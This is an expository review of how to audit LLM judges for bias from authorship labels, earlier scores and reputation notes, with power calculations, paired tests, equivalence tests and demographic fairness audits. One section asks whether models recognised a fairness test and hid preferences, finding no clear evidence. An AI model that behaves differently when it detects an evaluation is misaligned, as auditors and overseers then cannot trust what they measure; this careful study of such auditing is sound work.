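Chae and colleagues repeated the test on full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Across 85 pairs, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, this is about a third of the effect on story elements. The label also raised novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so general leniency can't fully explain its effect. The models may score this way because they associate their own ideas with ambition, but the experiment did not test this.

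The effects of authorship labels can also be small. Popov's filename test, described earlier, found average shifts of 0.2 points or less out of ten in three recent models.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of authors' institutions on reviews of machine-learning papers. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each of 165 conference submissions three times under each of three conditions: no author names, affiliations with highly ranked institutions, and affiliations with invented institutions whose names sounded minor.

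| Reviewer | No authors | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers and compared how often the reviewers found them. The odds of detection were 1.09 times as high with prestigious authors as with no authors (p = 0.19), and 1.04 times as high with low-prestige authors (p = 0.49). These p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 and 0.93 to 1.16, which rule out a large effect on detection.

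The null result for scores is weaker evidence of fairness. When the models read the text without author names, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers. Human reviewers' averages for the same groups were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. A reviewer that barely responds to a paper's quality may not respond to its authors either. Alharbi reports no interval for the score differences and no margin below which a difference would count as negligible. The invented institutions were both unknown and unprestigious, so the test could not separate the effects of the two.

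### Showing a judge an earlier score

Developers often have a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see its earlier scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing an earlier score affects the next one. They had eight judges grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, answer and rubric. In another, it also labeled the answer a revision and included an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below the acceptance threshold of 4.

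The researchers made 192,000 calls on only 20 texts, so they based their intervals on variation between texts rather than treating every call as independent evidence.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
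| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

In psychology, anchoring means that a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. The main experiment doesn't show that anchoring occurred. Every earlier score was below 4, so a pull towards that score and a general penalty for revised work would both lower the result. An earlier score of 5, or an irrelevant number in the same place in the prompt, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

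Two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 give conflicting clues about anchoring to an earlier score. For one piece of creative writing, the extra information raised the probability of a score beginning with 4 from 7% to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27, which looks like anchoring.

Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated the test on the same summary with an added instruction to disregard earlier scores and revision information. The value of the earlier score then no longer affected the new score, but the extra information still lowered the average by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. An auditor who only checked whether higher earlier scores led to higher new ones would have concluded that the instruction worked.

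The team also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. For 219 of them, the researchers supplied a wrong label as the earlier verdict, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, a drop of 7.8 points (3.2 to 12.3). An older classifier had mislabelled the other 222, and showing GPT-4.1 that classifier's label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. Because the correct answers are known, these changes are clearly errors. But GPT-4.1 was never shown a correct earlier label, so the test measures the harm from wrong labels and not any benefit from right ones, although a real system would supply both.

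The warning helped on the first group. The estimated loss of accuracy was zero, but the interval ran from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also tested information that was plainly wrong, by attaching to each proposal a list of defects taken from a different one. A judge could have checked the list against the proposal's text. The lists lowered the scores of sound proposals by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 as the judge, by 0.30 with its successor, Qwen 3.6, and by about 0.27 with both versions of Gemma.

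### Notes about reputation and approval

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested a wider set of cues on 4,500 answers. The table shows how much the favourable and unfavourable versions of each cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's average score from its baseline of 5.84. The margin of error is about ±0.05.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers found the answer helpful, or unhelpful | −0.46 | −1.56 |
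| The author belongs to a well-regarded, or disliked, group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Added citations, or complaints that citations are missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| The answer is carefully revised, or unreviewed AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| The answer comes from GPT-4, or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |

The researchers conclude that judges penalise unfavourable cues more readily than they reward favourable ones. But in the first row, a note reporting that most reviewers liked the answer lowered its score by almost half a point. If attaching any note about reviewers has the same effect, and a favourable message adds as much as an unfavourable one subtracts, then the effect of the note's presence is −1.01 and that of its message is 0.55 in either direction. Most of the apparent penalty for disapproval would then come from the presence of a note. A neutral note, such as "Reviewers have read this answer",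 would test this explanation, but the study did not include one.

Three graduate students checked 250 pairs for each of the first four cues, but not for the GPT-4 and GPT-2 labels. They compared each altered answer with the original on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. The average ratings of overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99, well within the 0.3 margin the researchers had set in advance. The paper therefore treats the judge's penalties as an overreaction.

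The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the students and the judge did different tasks. The students saw both versions side by side, and in most cases the answers were identical apart from the note, so the students were almost certain to rate them equal. The judge saw only one version at a time. The students' ratings therefore confirm that the answers were equally good, but not that a person would have ignored the note. A closer human test would give each person only one version and check whether people who saw "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" gave lower scores.

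The researchers also examined Llama's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. Each cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. For three of the unfavourable cues, adding that shift to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from those for an altered answer brought the score back near its original level. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the model's reactions are systematic, but it doesn't show whether they are reasonable.

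### Why the results disagree

Differences between judges explain some of the disagreement. In one study, the same edits to the same texts showed a strong preference for length in one judge and none in another. But judges do not seem to have a general level of resistance to irrelevant cues. Of the three judges that appear in both Kapetanovic and colleagues' study and *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the one most affected in the first study was the least affected in the second. The table gives each change as a share of the scale's range.

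| Judge | A low earlier score | Average of seven unfavourable cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −8.2% | −4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.5% | −6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2% | −9.5% |

Passing an audit on one cue is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both amount to "someone else disliked this".

The effect of a cue also depends on the task. A low earlier score reduced the average grade by 0.34 points for factual answers but by only 0.05 for code reviews. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered scores by 1.21 points on school maths problems, which are easy to check, and by 1.03 on biomedical questions. Its largest effect was 2.46 points, on commonsense questions. These results do not fit very well with the idea that cues matter less when a judge can check the work.

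Differences in study design explain some of the null results. The Gemma comparison measured a gap between two judges, and Alharbi's reviewers gave nearly every paper a score of about 7. Neither result conflicts with studies that found large effects on individual scores.

How a cue reaches the judge may also matter. Alharbi's affiliations were a few words in a full-length paper, whereas Chae and colleagues' labels accompanied only 20 sentences and identified the work as the judge's own. The format of the verdict may matter too. A favourable note about reviewers lowered Llama's score when it graded a single answer, but the image judges in Huang and colleagues' test moved towards whichever of two edits such a statement favoured. If the presence of a note alone lowers a score, a comparison could hide that penalty, because the note appears in the prompt for both candidates. These studies also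 used different judges, texts and cues, so they don't isolate the effect of delivery. To measure it, an auditor would have to give one judge the same texts and move the same cue between the document, its label and the prompt, with a neutral cue in each place for comparison.

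## How many pairs does an audit need?

An audit of 50 pairs can have a margin of error so wide that its results are consistent with both a strong preference for long answers and no preference. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect the auditor wants to detect and how much the results vary between pairs.

### Why pairing helps

Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across answers, mostly because some answers are better than others. An auditor wants to know whether a confident tone adds 0.2 points. Comparing 200 confident answers with 200 unrelated hedged ones would give a standard error of 0.2 points, as large as the effect.

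A counterfactual pair avoids most of this noise. Both versions contain the same facts and the same faults, so subtracting one score from the other removes their influence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of an answer:

variance of the difference = variance of original scores + variance of edited scores − 2 × covariance of the two

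If the scores of the two versions each have a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.875, the variance of the differences is 4 + 4 − 7 = 1. The standard deviation of the differences, s, is then 1 point, compared with 2.8 points for unrelated answers.

The sample size follows from two requirements. By the usual 5% standard, an effect counts as significant if the average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is d, the average difference will be above d − 0.84 standard errors in 80% of audits. An audit that should detect the effect 80% of the time therefore needs d to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error for n pairs is s/√n, which gives:

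n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With s = 1 and d = 0.2, the auditor needs about 197 pairs. Without pairing, the same test would need about 1,570 answers in each group. Halving the effect to 0.1 points quadruples the number of pairs, to about 785.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of an existing design as 2.8 × s/√n. For 50 pairs with s = 1, it is 0.40 points.

The minimum detectable effect is a planning figure, and a smaller observed difference can still be significant. In Popov's filename test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored documents labelled with a rival's name 0.021 points lower than unlabelled ones. This difference was significant (p = 0.007), although the design's minimum detectable effect was 0.026. The design would miss a true effect of 0.021 more than 20% of the time.

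Small estimates from weak designs are common. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts, 36 of 68 results on three tasks were smaller than the minimum detectable effect for that judge and task. An auditor would have to run an equivalence test to show that the true effect is small, because a result below the minimum detectable effect is not evidence of that.

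### Pass or fail verdicts

For verdicts such as pass and fail, the standard method is McNemar's test. It ignores pairs whose verdict stayed the same and asks whether the flips favour one direction:

z = (up − down) / √(up + down)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The number of pairs needed depends on the share that flip, f, and the net shift, g:

n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − g²))² / g²

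If 15% of pairs flip and the net shift is 5 percentage points, 10% flip one way and 5% the other. The formula gives about 469 pairs, of which about 47 would flip one way and 23 the other.

Flips that cancel out make the same net shift harder to detect:

| Share of pairs that flip | Flips in each direction | Pairs needed to detect a net shift of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% and 0% | 155 |
| 15% | 10% and 5% | 469 |
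| 30% | 17.5% and 12.5% | About 940 |

Which version of the test is used also matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true effect. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, raised a false alarm only 2% of the time on average instead of 5%, which means it also misses more real effects. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gave p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gave p = 0.035.

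Auditors sometimes collect pairs but ignore the pairing in their analysis. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models' decisions, with shifts of 1.5 to 6.0 points measured on 766 to 2,500 pairs each. Only 35 of the 52 confidence intervals exclude zero. But the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups, so intervals that used the pairing would probably have been narrower.

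The values of f and g usually come from a pilot, and they can be misleading if the pilot is small. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compares the diagnoses of several models on the same patients. In a pilot of 30 cases comparing two models, only the first was right in 7 cases and only the second in 4. The researchers planned for a gap of 18 percentage points and calculated that they needed 156 cases, allowing for six comparisons. The pilot's counts imply a gap of only 10 points, which would take about 440 cases to detect.

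McNemar's test can't detect an edit that makes verdicts less stable without favouring either direction; only a comparison with reruns of the unedited text can. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that if 5% of verdicts flip on a rerun, an audit needs about 185 items to detect a flip rate 5 percentage points higher, and 477 to detect one 3 points higher. These figures treat the 5% as known exactly. If the auditor estimates it from one rerun of the same items, and flips on the rerun are unrelated to flips after the edit, McNemar's formula gives about 440 items for the 5-point difference. Fewer are needed if the same items tend to flip in both tests.

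### New items or repeated grading?

An auditor with a budget of 4,000 calls to a judge could grade 20 pairs many times each, or many more pairs a few times each. The two plans reduce different kinds of error.

Let the true effect of the edit vary between items with a standard deviation of ω, and let each grade contain random call noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the judge grades each version K times, averaging leaves noise with a variance of σ²/K in each version's score. The difference between the two versions therefore has a variance of:

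ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K = ω² + 2σ²/K

Averaging over n items divides this by n, so:

standard error = √((ω² + 2σ²/K) / n)

Suppose ω is 0.3 points and σ is 0.5 points. With 20 items graded 100 times per version, the variance is (0.09 + 0.005)/20 = 0.00475, and the standard error is 0.069. With 200 items graded 10 times per version, the variance is (0.09 + 0.05)/200 = 0.0007, and the standard error is 0.026.

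| Items | Grades per version | Total calls | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.069 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

The total number of calls is C = 2nK, and substituting it into the formula shows why more items always win for a fixed number of calls:

standard error² = ω²/n + 4σ²/C

The second term depends only on the total number of calls, however the auditor divides them. The first term falls only when the auditor adds items, so with 20 items the standard error can't drop below 0.3/√20 = 0.067, no matter how many calls the auditor makes.

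New items cost more than new calls, though, because someone has to write and check each edit. If preparing a pair costs *a* times as much as a call, the most efficient number of grades per version is (σ/ω) × √*a*. In this example, that is about 10 grades per version if a pair costs as much as 36 calls. Regardless of cost, at least some items need two or more grades per version, because an auditor can't tell call noise from real differences between items with only one grade each.

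Repetition is particularly useful when the set of items is fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between repeated answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. Averaging repeated answers lowered this to 2–4 points. Wang studied models solving problems, so the relative size of the two kinds of noise may be different for judges. Some judges almost never change a verdict on a rerun, and an ordinary reward model returns the same score every time, so repeating those calls helps little or not at all.

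Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering a set of yes/no questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the call noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the calls cannot reduce that variance.

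### What four documents can show

Popov's filename study is an extreme case of repeated grading. With three judges, four documents, six labels and 152 repetitions, it took 10,944 calls. The judges were much less noisy than the free model Popov had used to plan the study, so the minimum detectable effects (at 80% power) were only 0.019 to 0.064 points, well below the target of 0.1.

For Gemini 4 Argon, the average gap between the "from Chen" and "from Sergey" labels is −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of −0.085 to −0.022. That precision applies to the four documents tested, which were an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an exam answer and part of a book. The gaps for the individual documents varied much more, at −0.35, −0.11, +0.01 and +0.24.

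If we treat the four documents as a random sample of a wider population, we have to estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those four numbers. Their standard deviation is about 0.25, so the standard error is about 0.12. With only four documents, the 95% interval extends about 0.39 points either way. The data therefore don't show whether Gemini would favour Sergey or Chen on documents in general, and more repetitions on the same four wouldn't help.

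Some findings still hold under this stricter calculation. Gemini scored all four documents 0.07 to 0.35 points lower when the filename included the name of an AI system than when it included "Sergey" or was neutral. Treating the documents as a sample gives an interval of about −0.39 to −0.02, which just excludes zero.

The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction for benchmarks in its February 2026 *New Report*, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

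Popov's second study used 90 texts. Three language models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, and the same three judges scored every text 12 times under each of eight labels. The 25,920 valid responses cost about $48, compared with about $36 for the first study. Popov treated the brief as the unit of analysis, so the intervals account for differences between topics.

All three judges scored texts with AI labels lower than texts with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, the average difference was negative for all 30 briefs. The first study's averages imply that AI labels raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores by only about 0.03 points relative to the two human names, and the difference ranged from about −0.09 to +0.15 across the four documents. Claude seems to have reversed itself between studies because the first study's 0.12-point increase came from a comparison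 that also included the unlabelled file, which Claude scored low.

The larger sample also gives a better estimate of how consistent each judge's label bias is. Popov split the variation caused by labels into a part that is the same for every text and a part that depends on the text.

| Judge | Persistent share, four human texts | Persistent share, 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
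| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

Four texts were too few to show whether Claude's label bias was almost entirely persistent or almost entirely dependent on the text. Ninety made it clear that the bias depended mostly on the text. An audit that reported only the average bias would therefore miss most of Claude's reaction to labels.

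Because language models wrote the second set, the study could also test whether judges prefer their own family's writing when it is unlabeled. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 0.55 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. But the 90 texts provide little evidence about human writing, for which the study still has only four documents.

### When observations are not independent

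The same problem arises when an audit reuses its items under many conditions. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as pieces of code or forum comments, both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. This produced 8,387 observations, each comparing one model's verdicts on one item with and without a particular kind of history. The average shift was about five percentage points.

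Each item appears in about 133 observations, and those observations resemble each other. The usual correction uses their correlation, which Temkit estimated at 0.066:

effective sample size = 8,387 / (1 + 132 × 0.066) ≈ 864

Temkit reports this as about 870 independent observations. Even a weak correlation matters when each item appears so often. Ten times as many observations on the same 63 items would raise the effective number only to about 940, and no number of observations on those items could raise it above 63/0.066, or about 955.

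The correction made one result, on content moderation, doubtful. A test that treated the observations as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million. When Temkit resampled whole items instead, the 95% interval ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. Only 21 of the 63 items concerned content moderation.

The figure of 870 may still be too high for a claim about judges in general. Each model supplied about 700 observations, and the correlation between observations from the same model was 0.026. Applying the formula to models instead of items gives an effective sample size of about 440.

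In other data, the adjustment is often large. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Paraphrases of a question form the same kind of cluster, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

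### When the judge compares two answers

When a judge sees each pair in both orders, the auditor usually discards ties and verdicts that depend on the order, which shrinks the sample.

Zhang and Fan (2026) calculated the effect of this in *The Resolution Blind Spot*. They fine-tuned a small model to teach computer science in Chinese and used a judge to compare different versions of it on 144 prompts. In one comparison, 22 prompts produced a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers. Each version won 61 of the other 122.

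With that many decisive verdicts, the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points above an even split, meaning one version would need a true win rate of about 63% for the test to detect its advantage 80% of the time. If its true win rate were 55%, the test would detect the advantage only about 16% of the time. Across the comparisons, the judge also changed its verdict with the order more often when the two models were close, so small differences need more decisive verdicts but produce fewer of them.

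| True win rate among decisive verdicts | Prompts needed if 20% are indecisive |
|---|---|
| 65% | 113 |
| 60% | 249 |
| 55% | 983 |
| 53% | 2,737 |

The team treated the 61–61 result as a reason to reject the newer version. But on 1,359 multiple-choice questions, that version scored 2.9 points higher than the one they kept (p = 0.008). Zhang and Fan blame the judge test's lack of power. The two tests measured different skills, though, so the models may have been equally good at the written explanations the judge compared.

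### Testing many features

An audit that tests 12 harmless features at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has to reach p < 0.0042, and the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. The number of pairs grows by a factor of:

(2.87 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.75

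The auditor therefore needs about 75% more pairs per feature. The 197 pairs in the first example become about 344, and the 469 pass/fail pairs become about 822. With the original number of pairs, the minimum detectable effect would be about 32% larger.

An audit that runs more tests needs more pairs per test to detect the same effect, once it corrects for multiple comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses 100 pairs per contrast to audit language models that stand in for survey respondents. Without correction, the design could detect effects as small as 0.28 standard deviations. With the strictest correction, equivalent to Bonferroni for about 1,560 tests, the smallest detectable effect rose to 0.50. The design could still detect the effect of changing a respondent's education (0.59), but not the effect of changing their gender (0.12), which would take about 545 pairs even without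 a correction.

Holm's method, which Popov used, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never has less power. It compares the smallest of 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. An auditor can also name one or two main features in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

Correcting for multiple tests limits false alarms only among the tests that the auditor counts. In their re-analysis of MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues corrected for 12 tests at a time, but they had ten such groups, one for each combination of five measures and two models. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 120 tests could therefore have been well above 5%. The correction also made effects harder to detect. On one question, the larger model reacted more to uncertain language than to a matched placebo edit (p = 0.016), but the result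 did not pass the corrected threshold.

### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

If an edit lowers a judge's probability of "pass" from 95% to 85%, the judge has reacted to it, but its most likely verdict is still "pass". Flip rates often miss such changes. An auditor can measure them directly when the model reports the probability of each possible answer.

Yang and colleagues used a simulation to test how much this helps. They took two models' real probabilities for yes/no medical questions and added random shifts to imitate the effect of rewording. They added a second random shift, of known size, to imitate the effect of a targeted edit. They ran 1,000 simulated audits for each combination of settings and counted how often each measure detected the second shift.

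In a typical case, the probability-based measures detected moderate shifts almost every time, while flip rates detected them little more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. The gap was widest when nearly all answers were the same. On one question, the smaller model's answer was "yes" for 99 of 100 prompts, so there were almost no flips to count. When there was no effect, the probability-based measures gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, so excessive false alarms do not explain their advantage.

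The biography experiment showed a similar pattern. On a smaller set of 1,724 texts, swapping gender changed the smaller Qwen model's probabilities significantly more than paraphrasing did, but the difference in flip rate was not significant (p = 0.093).

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of probabilities over a well-designed audit of verdicts. It drew one random answer per prompt, so the flip rates included random variation between calls that the probabilities did not. Averaging repeated verdicts would recover some of the lost statistical power. The simulated shifts also had no consistent direction, so the results provide little evidence about how well the net shift would perform as a measure.

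Yang and colleagues note that some closed models, such as Claude, do not provide probabilities, and that probabilities are not meaningful for open-ended answers. They are also a problem when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the judge has just written, and different reasoning might have led to a different verdict.

In these cases, the auditor can estimate the probability by running the judge repeatedly, but detecting a fall from 95% to 85% on a single answer would take about 140 runs of each version.

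## Can the audit itself create or hide an effect?

An audit with clean edits and plenty of pairs can still give a wrong answer, because the result also depends on how the auditor asks for the verdict. Studies of whether language models discriminate in hiring have reached opposite conclusions. They used different models, job applications and question formats, so we can't tell by comparing them which of these differences affected the results.

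Vohra and Ravikiran put the same applications through several formats to follow up on Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a benchmark in which models allocate charitable aid. Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

### The same applications in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal occurs elsewhere, using 12 profiles each from hiring, lending and emergency triage. They gave every profile 40 names, chosen to signal gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including side experiments.

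The main comparison was between Black and White applicants for jobs:

| Format | Difference for Black applicants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes/no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking among four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

None of the study's 36 planned comparisons across groups, fields and formats was significant after correction for multiple tests, but this doesn't rule out an effect. The rating advantage in hiring was about half of Lukk's +0.090, and its interval just excludes zero. The advantage in lending was almost the same, at +0.045, with a p-value of about 0.003, but when only one of the 36 p-values is small, the correction requires it to be below about 0.0014. Two results this similar could reflect a weak preference. But the difference in triage was only +0.003, and when two of the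 models reasoned before rating job applications, the advantage they gave Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

### How to read a null result

Researchers can check whether an audit could have found an effect by planting one of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
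|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects the larger disparities but cannot distinguish the two smallest from zero. Because the disparities were inserted into the rankings, this tests the statistics, not whether the models associate the names with groups. If a model did not associate a name with any group, the audit would find nothing even if the model was biased.

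An equivalence test asks a different question, whether the effect is smaller than a margin that the auditor fixed in advance. The usual version passes if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero:

|estimate| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins at the effects Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions.

| Comparison | Standard error | Far end of the 90% interval | Margin | Published effect excluded? |
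|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.023 | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking, 150 sets | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, ranking, 750 sets | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |
| Lending, ranking | 0.047 | At least 0.077 | 0.067 | No |
| Triage, ranking | 0.083 | At least 0.137 | 0.067 | No |

The lending and triage rankings would have failed even with an estimate of zero, because 1.645 standard errors is more than the margin. Those results neither detect the published penalty nor rule it out.

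The hiring ranking passed only after the researchers saw the first result and added 600 sets, a change they disclosed. They also switched to a simpler statistical model, which alone cut the standard error on the original 150 sets from 0.090 to about 0.057. The margin of 0.067 came from Lukk's result for Asian applicants, but the extended test compares Black and White applicants, so it does not rule out a penalty of that size for Asian applicants.

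The hiring ratings show that an effect can pass an equivalence test and still differ from zero. Their 90% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.08, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the published one. The test's margin was generous because it was the size of an earlier estimate, not the smallest disparity that would matter to an applicant. With a margin half as large, the effect would not have passed.

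Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Both differences had the same sign as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero, so the rerun does not settle whether the reversal depends on the aid requests themselves.

### Did the models recognise the test?

A model might also show no bias because it detects that it is being tested. In the version of the ranking task that made the test most obvious, four candidates had the same application and differed only in name, with one name from each racial or ethnic group. The models ranked the candidates as tied every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the earlier request and asked what its purpose was. The models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options, and gave a similar answer 89% of the time when asked to respond in their own words.

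The ties are no evidence that the models recognised the audit and hid their preferences, though they don't rule it out. The models also tied every set in which the candidates came from the same demographic group and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They described these sets as fairness or bias tests just as often, although there was no racial preference to hide. A tie is the correct answer for identical applications, and the instructions allowed it.

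Listing "fairness" as an option seems to have suggested the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran also built sets that disguised the comparison, and placebo sets that looked similar but contained no demographic contrast. When choosing from the list, the models labelled 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of the placebo sets as fairness tests. When answering an open question in their own words, they did so for only 2% and 5%. A keyword rule scored the open replies, so it may have missed some cases where a model recognised the test. Both questions came after the ranking, so the answers don't show what a model had noticed while ranking.

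In a disguised set, the four applications differ in quality, so the model has real reasons to rank them and no single prompt looks like an audit. The auditor balances names, quality and position across sets. The simplest arrangement needs four sets, where 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest:

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
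| Set B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| Set C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Set D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once at each level of quality and once in each position, so neither quality nor position can explain a difference between the groups' average ranks. The models tied none of the disguised sets, and all of the study's ranking estimates come from those sets. The design is less precise than a counterfactual pair because the applications within a set are no longer identical.

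### Ties and order

Vohra and Ravikiran did not forbid ties, because a model that must rank identical applications has to choose arbitrarily. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested the effect of forbidding ties on nine open models. Their 620 résumés differed only in a closing section on activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background or at none. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of pairs. When ties were forbidden, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they selected résumés from other backgrounds 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones.

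Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious because it disappeared once they allowed ties, but that may be too strong. If each résumé came first equally often, a preference for the first position would help both groups equally and leave the ratio at 1. Forbidding ties may have exposed a weak preference for one group that affects the choice only when the résumés are otherwise equal. Such a preference would matter to applicants if the employer's system forbade ties, so an audit should use the same format as the system it assesses.

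Single ratings can also hide a preference that comparisons reveal. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 audit of judges that grade speech, one judge gave about 85% of recordings the same whole-number score with and without added silence. When it compared the two versions directly, the one with added silence won only 6.9% of the time. The judge strongly preferred recordings without added silence, but the difference was usually too small to change the score by a full point.

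Order affects rankings as well as pairwise choices. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that order matters more than demographics.

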